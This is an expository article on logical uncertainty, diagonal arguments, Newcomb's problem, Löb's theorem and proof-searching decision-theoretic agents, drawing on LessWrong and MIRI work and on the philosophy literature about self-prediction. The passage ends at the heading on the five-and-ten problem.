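# Logical uncertainty and diagonalisation in agents that model their own future choices

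## Background: an agent as a program inside the world it reasons about

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic and computation already settle, such as the output of a program that one has not finished running. Mathematicians have it about unproved conjectures. An agent trying to predict its own choice has it too, because the choice is the output of a computation that the agent has not finished. This case is unusual because other things in the world can depend on that output. Somebody may have predicted the choice, copied the agent, or set up a payoff that depends on what the agent can prove about itself. Diagonal arguments use such dependence to construct an object that differs from every prediction or listing of it, as Turing did in his proof that no program can decide which programs halt. The relevant results come partly from mathematical logic and partly from a smaller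 literature, dating from about 2009, that consists largely of posts on the forum LessWrong and papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

### The textbook agent

In textbook decision theory, an agent has a list of options and should pick the one with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, then add the results: EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the rule this way and notes that the probabilities depend on the option. Rival theories differ on what kind of dependence this should be.

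The rule presupposes that outcomes are a function of actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a man playing a video game that takes button presses as input and outputs pixels. Alexei can hold the entire game in his head, so he can imagine the result of each input and choose the best, without ever having to think about himself. The standard formal model of such a player is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which has a probability distribution over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic". They contrast Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to optimise. Which action she takes is a fact about that environment, and since she takes only one, it is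 unclear what comparing it with the others would mean.

People and machines are also inside the world, and the textbook rule mostly serves them well as long as nothing else in the world depends on how they decide. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a case where something else does. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each program treats its opponent as part of the outside world and gives probability p to the opponent's cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p, and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p), which is 2p + 1. Defection is worth exactly 1 more whatever p is, so both programs defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

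According to Soares and Fallenstein, the error is to hold p fixed while varying the agent's own action, since the two programs can never act differently. Many decision theorists disagree, holding that it is rational to defect even against one's own copy because defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the copy does. The same dispute arises when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent matches the agent's move nine times in ten, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

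Researchers have tried to move the AIXI model inside its world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent predicts its own actions jointly with its observations. This couples its beliefs about itself with its beliefs about the environment, and lets it use its model of itself to predict other agents.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the copy. William Newcomb devised it and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers, according to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

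Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes the whole situation as a short program. Here it is lightly rewritten, with 1 for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both:

```
def world():
    # the predictor fills the boxes
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    # the agent makes its choice
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
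        return transparent + opaque
```

The world program calls the agent program twice, once for the predictor's simulation and once for the real choice. Leaving the definition of agent() blank makes the world program a *decision problem*, into which any agent program can be inserted. The simplest candidates are the two constant agents, each of which always returns its own fixed number.

| Agent program | Predictor's call | Opaque box | Real choice | Payoff |
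|---|---|---|---|---|
| always returns 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| always returns 2 | 2 | $0 | 2 | $1,000 |

The usual payoff table for the problem has two more cells: $1,001,000 for an agent that takes both boxes after the predictor expected it to take one, and $0 for an agent that takes one after the predictor expected it to take both. In the full table, two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, which is the classic argument for it. But no deterministic agent program can make world() return $1,001,000 or $0, because agent() takes no input and both calls to it must give the same answer. The line that fills the opaque box runs before the agent chooses, so a two-boxer may object that the contents are already fixed, but that line itself computes the agent's choice.

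Given such a program, an agent could substitute each constant for agent() in turn and keep the better one. A commenter suggested roughly this under Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), and Slepnev conceded that a cleverer method adds little for simple worlds. But substitution fails when the predictor runs agent2(), a program with different text that always returns the same value as agent(), because it changes the real choice and leaves the prediction as it was. An agent that can prove the two programs equivalent avoids this mistake, which is why agents in this literature look for *proofs* about what follows from their output. In Newcomb's problem the useful proofs are short, because "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000" both follow from the text of world() alone, without examining the agent's own code.

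### How a program gets hold of its own text

To prove things about agent2(), however, the agent does need its own code. At first sight it cannot have it. A program that stored its own source as a string would have to store that string inside the string, and so on without end. Programmers get round this with a *quine*, which takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The trick is to store a template with a gap in it, then fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. In Python two lines are enough:

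```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the template, in which %r marks the gap. The second line puts the template, including its quotation marks, into the gap and prints the result, which is the two-line program character for character. The program could also pass this text to a proof checker instead of printing it. The recursion theorem of computability theory shows that any program that needs its own source as an input can be rewritten to produce that source itself. Two programs can produce each other's text in the same way, which is how Demski and Garrabrant let an agent and its universe refer to each other.

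An agent can have its own source code without knowing what that code returns. It cannot find out by running the code, because an agent() that begins by running agent() never finishes. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, adds that running the source would not help anyway, because the question is what the source ought to be.

### Logical omniscience, and a digit of pi

Ordinary probability theory does not fit an agent in this position, because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows where the assumption enters, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the claim about the digit is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since anything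 implies a truth. So a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. Somebody who has not computed the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10 per cent, but that answer breaks the laws of probability in either case. The paper traces this observation back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

They also distinguish logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind. A reasoner may know a machine's algorithm and still be unsure of its output. If the input came from a coin toss the reasoner did not see, thinking won't help, and the reasoner has to look at the coin. But if the machine is computing whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking alone can remove it.

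An agent cannot just assign a probability to a logical claim and otherwise reason as before. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi is odd, for which one half seems the natural probability. One of the two parities is a logical falsehood, and by the *principle of explosion* a falsehood implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A bettor who gives that parity a probability of one half and still accepts every valid inference must therefore value the bet at half a billion dollars or more.

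A milder remedy, which Garrabrant and colleagues associate with Ian Hacking among others, is to let the reasoner break the rule about implications until it has proved the implication in question. They object that this doesn't settle what its probabilities should be before the proof, when it needs them. The standard defence of the probability laws has the same problem. The defence is that a reasoner who breaks the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money for certain. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can arrange such a loss using a single logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only an omniscient reasoner is completely safe from Dutch books. Their own proposal, the logical inductor, has to be safe only against traders with limited computing power.

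Omniscience is unrealistic, and it also causes a problem when an agent evaluates its own choices. Suppose an omniscient agent faces Newcomb's problem and its code returns 1. The agent knows this, so to evaluate two-boxing it must reason from the false premise that agent() = 2. Any conditional with a false premise is true, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000". Slepnev gives the example "if agent() = 2, then Santa appears", and notes that in a computable universe such conditionals are provable as well as true. Using conditional probabilities also fails, because the agent gives agent() = 2 a probability of zero, and conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero.

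This matters even though the agent was never going to take the other action, because an agent's beliefs about the options it rejects are part of why it rejects them. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post described a world that returns 1,000 if the agent picks action 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent believes that action 1 leads to a payoff of 1 and action 2 to a payoff of 5. It picks action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the one about action 1 only because the agent did not take it. An adviser could tell an agent only true conditionals and still steer it to the worst option available.

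Giving the agent a little doubt about its hardware does not solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is nearly certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The conditional probabilities are now defined, but conditional on taking the best action, the agent should expect to be damaged, and would pay a lot to be reset. It may therefore rate the best action lower, even though taking that action would not cause any damage.

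### Peano arithmetic, the box and Löb's theorem

To derive what such agents do, we must first specify what counts as a proof. The usual choice is *Peano arithmetic* (PA), a formal system with axioms for zero, the successor of a number, addition, multiplication and induction. Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "p is a correct proof of formula x" becomes a relation between two numbers. Runs of programs can be coded in the same way, so PA can express "agent() returns 1" as a sentence of arithmetic. It can also express "there is a proof of A in PA", which logicians write as □A.

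The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three properties of the box. If PA proves A, it also proves □A, because a proof is a finite object that can be checked within arithmetic. If PA proves an implication and its premise, it also proves the conclusion, and PA proves that this holds. PA also proves □A → □□A, which means that whatever is provable is provably provable. However, PA cannot in general prove □A → A. Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, but that judgement is made from outside the system.

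In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability in PA. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving a more general result now called Löb's theorem. If PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S", then PA proves S.

The proof starts from the diagonal lemma, which is the quining trick carried over to arithmetic. It supplies a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "if B is provable, then S". Now assume that PA proves □S → S, and reason inside PA:

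1. Suppose B has a proof. Then "if B is provable, then S" has one too, being equivalent to B. "B is provable" also has a proof, by the third property of the box. Combining the two gives a proof of S. So □B → □S.
2. By assumption □S → S, and therefore □B → S.
3. But "□B → S" is equivalent to B. PA has just proved B.
4. Since PA has proved B, it also proves □B, and step 2 then yields S.

When S is a contradiction, "if S is provable, then S" is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove that claim only if it also proves the contradiction. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

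Andrew Critch, in *Open technical problem*, informally reads Löb's theorem as a claim about prophecies: if a reasoner believes that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, the reasoner will believe it. For example, suppose a program searches through all the proofs of PA, one after another, and returns 1 if it ever finds a proof that it returns 1. PA can verify from the code that if "this program returns 1" is provable, then the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the program returns 1, so the search finds the proof and the program returns 1, even though nothing in the code seems to favour stopping over searching for ever. An agent that acts on what it proves about itself can thus make a statement true by proving it, whether or not its designers would have wanted it to be true. Patrick LaVictoire, in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*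 (2015), says the theorem matters here because it shows the basic self-reference at work when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

Working with coded proofs directly is laborious, so most of the agent literature uses a shorthand called Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. Its formulas contain only the box, "and", "or", "not", "implies" and letters for sentences. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves exactly those formulas that are provable in PA whatever sentences replace the letters. *A primer on provability logic*, written by Benja Fallenstein for researchers on these agents, highlights that a computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, and that any definition in which a sentence refers to itself only inside boxes has a solution without the self-reference, unique up to provable equivalence. For example, "p is true exactly when p is not provable"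 has the solution "PA is consistent". If an agent and its world refer to each other only through what PA can prove about them, one can therefore calculate what both will do.

### Four decision theories

A decision theory has to specify which questions an agent should ask, because a proof system determines only what the agent can derive. Four proposals recur in this literature.

- Evidential decision theory rates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it.
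- Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, and holds fixed everything that the action does not cause.
- Timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, treats the choice as the output of an abstract computation and asks what follows if that computation gives one output or another, wherever it runs.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which began with Dai's post, asks what follows if the agent's program returns a given action, or adopts a given *policy* (a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation), without first conditioning on what the agent has observed.

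In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice does not cause the prediction, while the other three theories recommend taking one. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later developed the timeless idea into a theory in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two questions that these names conflate. The first is whether to condition on the decision, intervene on it in a causal model, or intervene on it in a model that also contains logical connections. The second is whether to select the decision rule before taking the observation into account. Combining the three answers to the first question with the two answers to the second gives six theories. An updateless causal theory, for instance, recommends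 taking one box in Newcomb's problem but defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

Dai's version is the closest to the programs above. The agent has source code S and an input X, which contains its memories and all its sensory input so far, and it has preferences about how certain world programs run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution over the ways those programs might run if S returns Y on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The distribution has to cover both programs that call S and programs that call something logically equivalent to S. Because the agent is not logically omniscient, it cannot simply deduce how these programs would run. Dai assigned the task of forming the distribution to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left open how it could work.

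## How a choice can be made to contradict a prediction of it

The "mathematical intuition subroutine" in Dai's theory has to form expectations about what programs will do. Some programs can call such a subroutine on themselves and act on the result, which limits how accurate it can be. Suppose somebody draws up a numbered list of predictors. Each takes the text of an agent program and the number of a situation, and answers "left" or "right". An agent can defeat the whole list with a single rule: in situation n, run predictor n on this agent's own text and the number n, then go the other way. The agent can get its own text by quining. With four invented predictors, the start of the list might look like this:

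| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | **left** | right | right | left |
| Predictor 2 | left | **left** | right | right |
| Predictor 3 | right | left | **right** | left |
| Predictor 4 | right | right | left | **left** |
| What the agent does | right | right | left | right |

Each predictor is wrong about the agent at least once, in the situation that shares its number. Georg Cantor used the same construction in 1891 to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. The name "diagonal argument" comes from the diagonal line of cells that the construction reverses.

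The rule only works on predictors that produce a prediction. If predictor 3 never finishes its calculation, the agent in situation 3 waits forever, and the predictor has made no false prediction.

### Turing's program and Putnam's sequence

Turing's halting argument is about a single predictor that has to handle every program. Let halts(p, x) be a program that always gives the right answer to the question whether program p eventually stops on input x. Anyone who had it could write this:

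```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass    # loop for ever
    else:
        return              # stop at once
```

When contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if halts(contrary, contrary) returns True and stops if it returns False. Both answers are wrong, so no such halts() exists. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, retells this as a contest between an agent and a "Universal Predictor", in which the agent simulates the predictor and then acts contrary to its prediction. The argument only rules out a predictor that works for every program. For many particular programs, it is easy to prove that they halt or that they don't.

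In 1963, Hilary Putnam applied the construction to learning from experience. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme to find a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam proved that no such formula could meet both of his requirements, which were that a computer could calculate it and that it would eventually detect any pattern a computer could generate.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for predicting the next bit of a sequence. If k of the first n bits were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. We can use the formula to generate a sequence that goes against its predictions, by writing 0 whenever it gives 1 a probability of one half or more, and writing 1 otherwise.

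| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. After an even number of bits, half are 1s, so the formula gives a 1 a probability of exactly one half, and the next bit is 0. After an odd number, there is one more 0 than there are 1s, so the probability is slightly less than one half, and the next bit is 1. The pattern is easy to spot, but Laplace's formula never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

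A better formula also has a bad sequence. For example, one formula starts at one half and afterwards gives 90 per cent probability to a change from the previous bit. It predicts alternation very well, but the same construction produces 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which Laplace's formula handles easily. Averaging the two formulas, and shifting weight by Bayes' rule towards whichever has predicted better, gives a third formula whose bad sequence begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. For any computable formula, the sequence that defeats it is also computable.

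Ray Solomonoff's predictor, on which AIXI relies, averages over all computable hypotheses and converges on the truth for every computable sequence. It can do so because it is uncomputable, so no program can run it and output the opposite of what it predicts. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that it fails.

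### What the contradiction proves

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) replaces the program with a person. Researchers have a machine that predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what people will do next. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do an action if he learns that a prediction gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more, and does it if the probability is lower. The machine is just as accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its output. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

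Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true: one process accurately predicts the outcome of any process; a second process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else; and someone manages to give the second process the first one's predictions. In the halting problem, people reject the first assumption. In the grandfather paradox, they usually reject the second and conclude that a time traveller cannot kill his own grandfather. Few reject the third, because nothing else suggests that the two processes could never be connected. In Bob's case, Askell leans towards rejecting universal prediction and does not find this very troubling, since the failures occur where the prediction itself affects what happens.

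The theorem applies only to an agent that can obtain a prediction of its choice before choosing, and that would respond to every possible prediction by doing something else. Any prediction such an agent obtains is wrong, but its choice can still be determined. Bob follows a fixed rule, and a researcher who has seen the machine's printout knows what he will do. The researcher can write down a correct prediction every time, provided that Bob doesn't read it.

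Hiding a prediction from an agent may not stop the agent from contradicting it. An agent with the predictor's source code and enough time can work out the prediction for itself. Keeping the forecast secret therefore protects a Newcomb predictor only from agents that cannot run it.

### Three ways for a predictor to survive

Having more time than the agent can protect a predictor from being contradicted. An agent that must act within a million steps cannot finish simulating a predictor that takes a billion, unless it finds a shortcut, whereas the predictor can run the agent to the end. If the agent has more time, the advantage is reversed, but the predictor still need not make a mistake. Vladimir_Nesov points out that some predictions are "formally correct by construction", such as those of a program that announces only what it has proved. An agent that acts against such predictions makes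 them impossible rather than false, and the program may stay silent. An agent can also use this trick of acting against predictions to keep its own reasoning from reaching a conclusion about its choice too early.

A conditional prediction such as "if this agent cooperates, its opponent will cooperate" may remain provable even when the unconditional prediction "this agent will cooperate" is not. Two programs can use such conditionals to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

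A predictor can also give a probability, which no single event can contradict if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, but this helps little against Bob. Suppose we score each forecast p by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if Bob acts and 0 if he doesn't. A forecast of one half or more makes him refrain, so the error is p², which is at least 0.25. A lower forecast makes him act, so the error is (1 − p)², which is more than 0.25. The predictor therefore can't score better than someone who knows nothing and always answers "50 per cent".

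Probabilities help more when the agent's response is gradual. If an agent who sees a forecast p acts with probability 1 − p, for example, a forecast of one half is correct. In general, if the probability of the action varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the probability it produces. Bob's rule has no such forecast because his response jumps from certain action to certain inaction at one half. Some theoretical oracles answer at random to smooth out jumps like this.

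Most agents, though, do not rebel against a prediction. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) describes someone who is slowly calculating which of two options suits him better. A friend who knows his preferences and calculates faster tells him, "I know you'll choose A". He stops calculating and chooses A, which involves no paradox. Gaifman also imagines a prophet, Jonah, who gives advice and predicts that his listener will follow it. Following the advice makes the prediction true. If the listener would have done whatever Jonah predicted, any prediction would have been correct, so its accuracy would not be evidence of Jonah's foresight.

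In *Diagonalization*, a LessWrong post about paranoia, Habryka (2025) uses the term to mean predicting an adversary and then choosing the best countermove. In his model, an agent is strictly more competent than another if it can easily predict everything the other will do, including how it will react to being predicted. The larger agent then "contains" the smaller one and can treat it like any other part of the environment. Habryka uses rock, paper, scissors to show that two agents cannot each contain the other. If A predicts that B will play rock, A plays paper. But if B predicts that, B plays scissors, and A's prediction is wrong.

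A commenter objected that there is probably no useful ordering of agents by size. Two agents can reason about each other without a regress, just as two quining programs can print each other's text, and neither is bigger. An agent can also diagonalise against itself. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, a weak predictor faces a powerful agent, and the agent has to keep its own thinking predictable if it wants the million. Habryka replied that he had not meant to propose a strict ordering and found the picture useful for adversarial cases. Bob's case supports the commenter. He defeats a machine that may be far more complicated than he is, and he doesn't need to simulate anything, because the researchers give him its output. The result depends on whose conclusion is available to whom before the choice.

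### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Askell notes that Bob could also play both parts, by being good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts. Philosophers have long argued about whether an ordinary person who is still deciding can assign a probability to what she will choose. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she can't, and Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

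The strong thesis would also rule out some probabilities for things other than the agent's own options. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem believes that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way she chooses, and that the million is in the box with probability 0.6. Her probability of one-boxing must then be (0.6 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.602. If the thesis rules out that probability, it also rules out the 0.6. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts this consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually present it, is not a proper decision problem.

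Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, starts from the idea that a probability shows itself in betting:

1. An agent's probability for an event is her *betting rate*, the price of a fair bet divided by its prize. A fair bet is one that she would as readily sell as buy. If she regards 90 as the fair price for a bet that pays 200, her probability is 0.45.
2. Let the event be her own action A. The alternative, B, is better than A by 4 units, so a bet on A will change her mind only if it brings a net gain of more than 4.
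3. Somebody offers her a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. The gain is 5, so she should buy the bet and do A. Had the bet cost 4 and paid 6, the gain would have been 2, and she should have declined it and done B.
4. The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, yet she accepts one and declines the other. So no betting rate determines which bets on A she takes, and she has no probability for A.

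Rabinowicz replies that step 3 needs an extra assumption. An agent who isn't sure she will go on to do A may also refuse the better bet, since she might lose her 10. She can be sure if she is certain of her own rationality, but that amounts to being certain of what she will do, which even the weak thesis rules out.

Levi has an argument of his own. Suppose option a is worth 10 and option b is worth 6, and somebody offers a bet that pays 5 if the agent chooses a, at a price of P. She now has four options:

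| | Choose a | Choose b |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 15 − P | 6 − P |
| Decline the bet | 10 | 6 |

At any price up to 5, buying the bet and choosing a is at least as good as every other option. The fair price therefore equals the prize, the betting rate is 1, and the agent must be certain that she will choose a. By the weak thesis, b was then never available. Since this would happen in every choice, rules of rational choice would never rule out any available option. Levi finds that unacceptable and instead gives up the agent's probabilities for her own choices.

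Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, an agent might be willing to buy a bet on a as part of a package with doing a, but refuse to pay 5 for the bet alone because it can return at most 5. Levi replies that buying the bet and doing a is, by hypothesis, an option the agent controls, so there is no room for such doubts. An agent who considers the bet by itself, unsure which action will follow, has stopped deliberating and is predicting.

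Levi's reply defends the calculation but weakens it as a measure of confidence. If the agent controls both the bet and the action, the price she will pay for the bet depends on which option she prefers and does not measure how confident she is. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make this point about Frank Ramsey's theory of probability, which defines degrees of belief by choices among gambles. A gamble on one's present choice only adds a reward to one of the options. Spohn and Levi are therefore right that probabilities for one's present choices do not exist within Ramsey's theory. Outside it, the betting arguments show only that ordinary bets cannot measure these probabilities. Levi calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", but he grants that having them need not be incoherent.

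Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure an agent's probabilities for her own actions. The agent commits to a price C for a bet that pays S if she does A, without any idea whether the other party will make her buy the bet or sell it. If she has to buy, she expects to gain P(A) × S − C, and if she has to sell, she expects to gain C − P(A) × S. One of these is negative unless C = P(A) × S, so an agent who guards against the worse case will accept only that price. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the commitment gives her no new reason to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare in practice, but the example shows that the probabilities need not be meaningless.

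### Reasons that refer to the choice itself

Besides arguments about bets, the case against self-prediction includes Gaifman's story about Eve, whose acquaintance Clive wants to borrow $1,000 from her. Eve values the outcomes at 13 if he repays with interest, 7 if he repays without it and −16 if he does not repay. By her own probabilities, lending is the better choice. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people, warns her that Clive will probably not repay, then adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

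Eve combines Cassandra's probabilities with her own. If she gives Cassandra's a weight of 0.8, lending has an expected value of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction and damage Cassandra's record. If the weight then drops to 0.7, lending has an expected value of +0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would confirm the prediction and raise the weight again, which would make refusing the better choice, so Eve has reason to regret either decision.

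Gaifman's solution is a principle of *acyclicity*, under which the reasons for choosing A may refer to A but not to the choosing of A, unless the choice is meant to signal something to somebody else. Eve therefore cannot use Cassandra's reliability as a reason for her choice while also using the choice as evidence of Cassandra's reliability. She should ignore the second prediction and refuse the loan. The principle also implies the strong thesis, since a probability of choosing A refers to the choosing. This is convincing advice for Eve, because she cares about the money, but it is less convincing for Bob. Askell supposes that Bob enjoys defying predictions, and sees nothing fallacious in his taking them into account. If an agent's payoff depends on how its choice compares with a forecast, an agent that leaves out the forecast ignores part of the problem.

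Rabinowicz also uses self-prediction to explain indecision in "Death in Damascus", where a man believes that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and is waiting for him there. The more he inclines towards Damascus, the likelier it seems that Death is there, and the better Aleppo looks. As he starts to favour Aleppo, the reverse happens. Without probabilities for his own choice, it is hard to explain why he cannot settle. Rabinowicz adds that an agent can save effort by giving little thought to unattractive options that she is unlikely to take anyway. He also asks why she should discard a well-supported estimate of what she will do merely because it is time to decide. These replies count against the claim that such probabilities are useless, but they do not show that every deliberating agent needs them.

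The philosopher Jim Joyce, whom Liu and Price quote at length, goes further and holds that deliberation requires an agent to have beliefs about her own decisions. He agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, but thinks that to avoid it, she need only leave the probability of A out of the calculation of A's value. For Joyce, an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on A, and when she is certain, she has decided. At each stage her confidence is evidence that she will decide on A, so she may set aside any other evidence about what she is likely to do.

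Joyce's deliberator has beliefs about her choice that make themselves true, whereas Bob's make themselves false. Evidence gathered beforehand doesn't settle what either of them should believe. But self-fulfilling beliefs don't by themselves lead to good decisions, because a belief that one will take the worse option would fulfil itself just as well. In Joyce's model, the rule that confidence follows desirability determines the choice. Liu and Price therefore find little real disagreement between Joyce and Ramsey, since Ramsey would describe as an intention what Joyce describes as a special kind of belief.

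Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, set out and answer several of his objections. Suppose you think in the afternoon that you are 50 per cent likely to choose red wine at dinner, and you begin to deliberate at seven o'clock. On the strong thesis, you then have no probability for choosing red until you have decided, although Bayesians hold that probabilities should change only in response to evidence. The thesis also rules out probabilities for events that depend on your choice. If you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, then you can have no probability for her worrying. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may predict your choice when you may not, since you usually have better evidence than they do.

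Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and now she is pacing the garden, working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent sure, and she has no new figure yet. The example shows that a missing probability need not be a disaster, but Marple has new evidence and a deliberating agent may have none. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and explain it by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. A person who is asked whether she believes it is raining thinks about the weather rather than inspecting her own mind, and in the same way she thinks about what to do when asked what she will do. This explains why she would not normally consult a forecast of her own choice, but it doesn't show that she could not have one.

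Liu and Price also give a case where the strong thesis fails. A man carries a digital assistant that estimates the probabilities of his next actions from his past behaviour. If "the agent" means the man together with the assistant, the agent has probabilities for its present options. An agent program can have a subroutine that makes the same kind of estimate, so for programs the thesis can only be a recommendation about design. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, likewise describes the thesis as a claim about what it is rational to take into account.

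Self-knowledge during deliberation also bears on whether evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing. According to the "tickle" defence, an agent who introspects already knows the beliefs and desires that lead to her choice, so the choice gives her no further evidence about the boxes, and she should take both. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies deliberation as a process that unfolds over time, and argues that, on an adequate understanding of deliberation, the defence works for some such processes. *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, 2026) is a recent contribution to the literature on tickles. The defence requires the agent to know whatever the predictor relied on. In the program version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the entire agent, including her introspection. Knowing her beliefs and desires would then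 stop her choice from being evidence about the prediction only if she also learned from them what her own program returns.

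## Agents that search for proofs about their own choice

An agent that reasons by proof can sometimes work out what its own code returns before it chooses, and this can lead it to take the worse option. The standard agent of this kind follows a proof-based version of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). It searches for proofs, usually in Peano arithmetic (PA), of sentences of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". Once it has proved a payoff for every action, it takes the action with the highest proved payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits Slepnev with making this model precise.

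Soares and Fallenstein compare the proof-searching agent with a version of UDT that uses a graph of causal and logical connections, in which the agent's algorithm is a single node. Drawing the graph requires finding every copy of the algorithm in the world, including copies written in other programming languages, and accounting for partial imitations, such as an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time. The proof-searching agent does not need the graph. The world program already determines the payoff, so the agent accounts for the relevant copies by finding a proof about the payoff.

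The method's weakness is that its "if" is a material conditional. If PA can prove that the agent does not take an action, it can also prove that the action leads to any payoff, as with Slepnev's conditional about Santa. The literature uses the term *spurious counterfactual* for a provable but misleading conditional that is true only because the agent does not take the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

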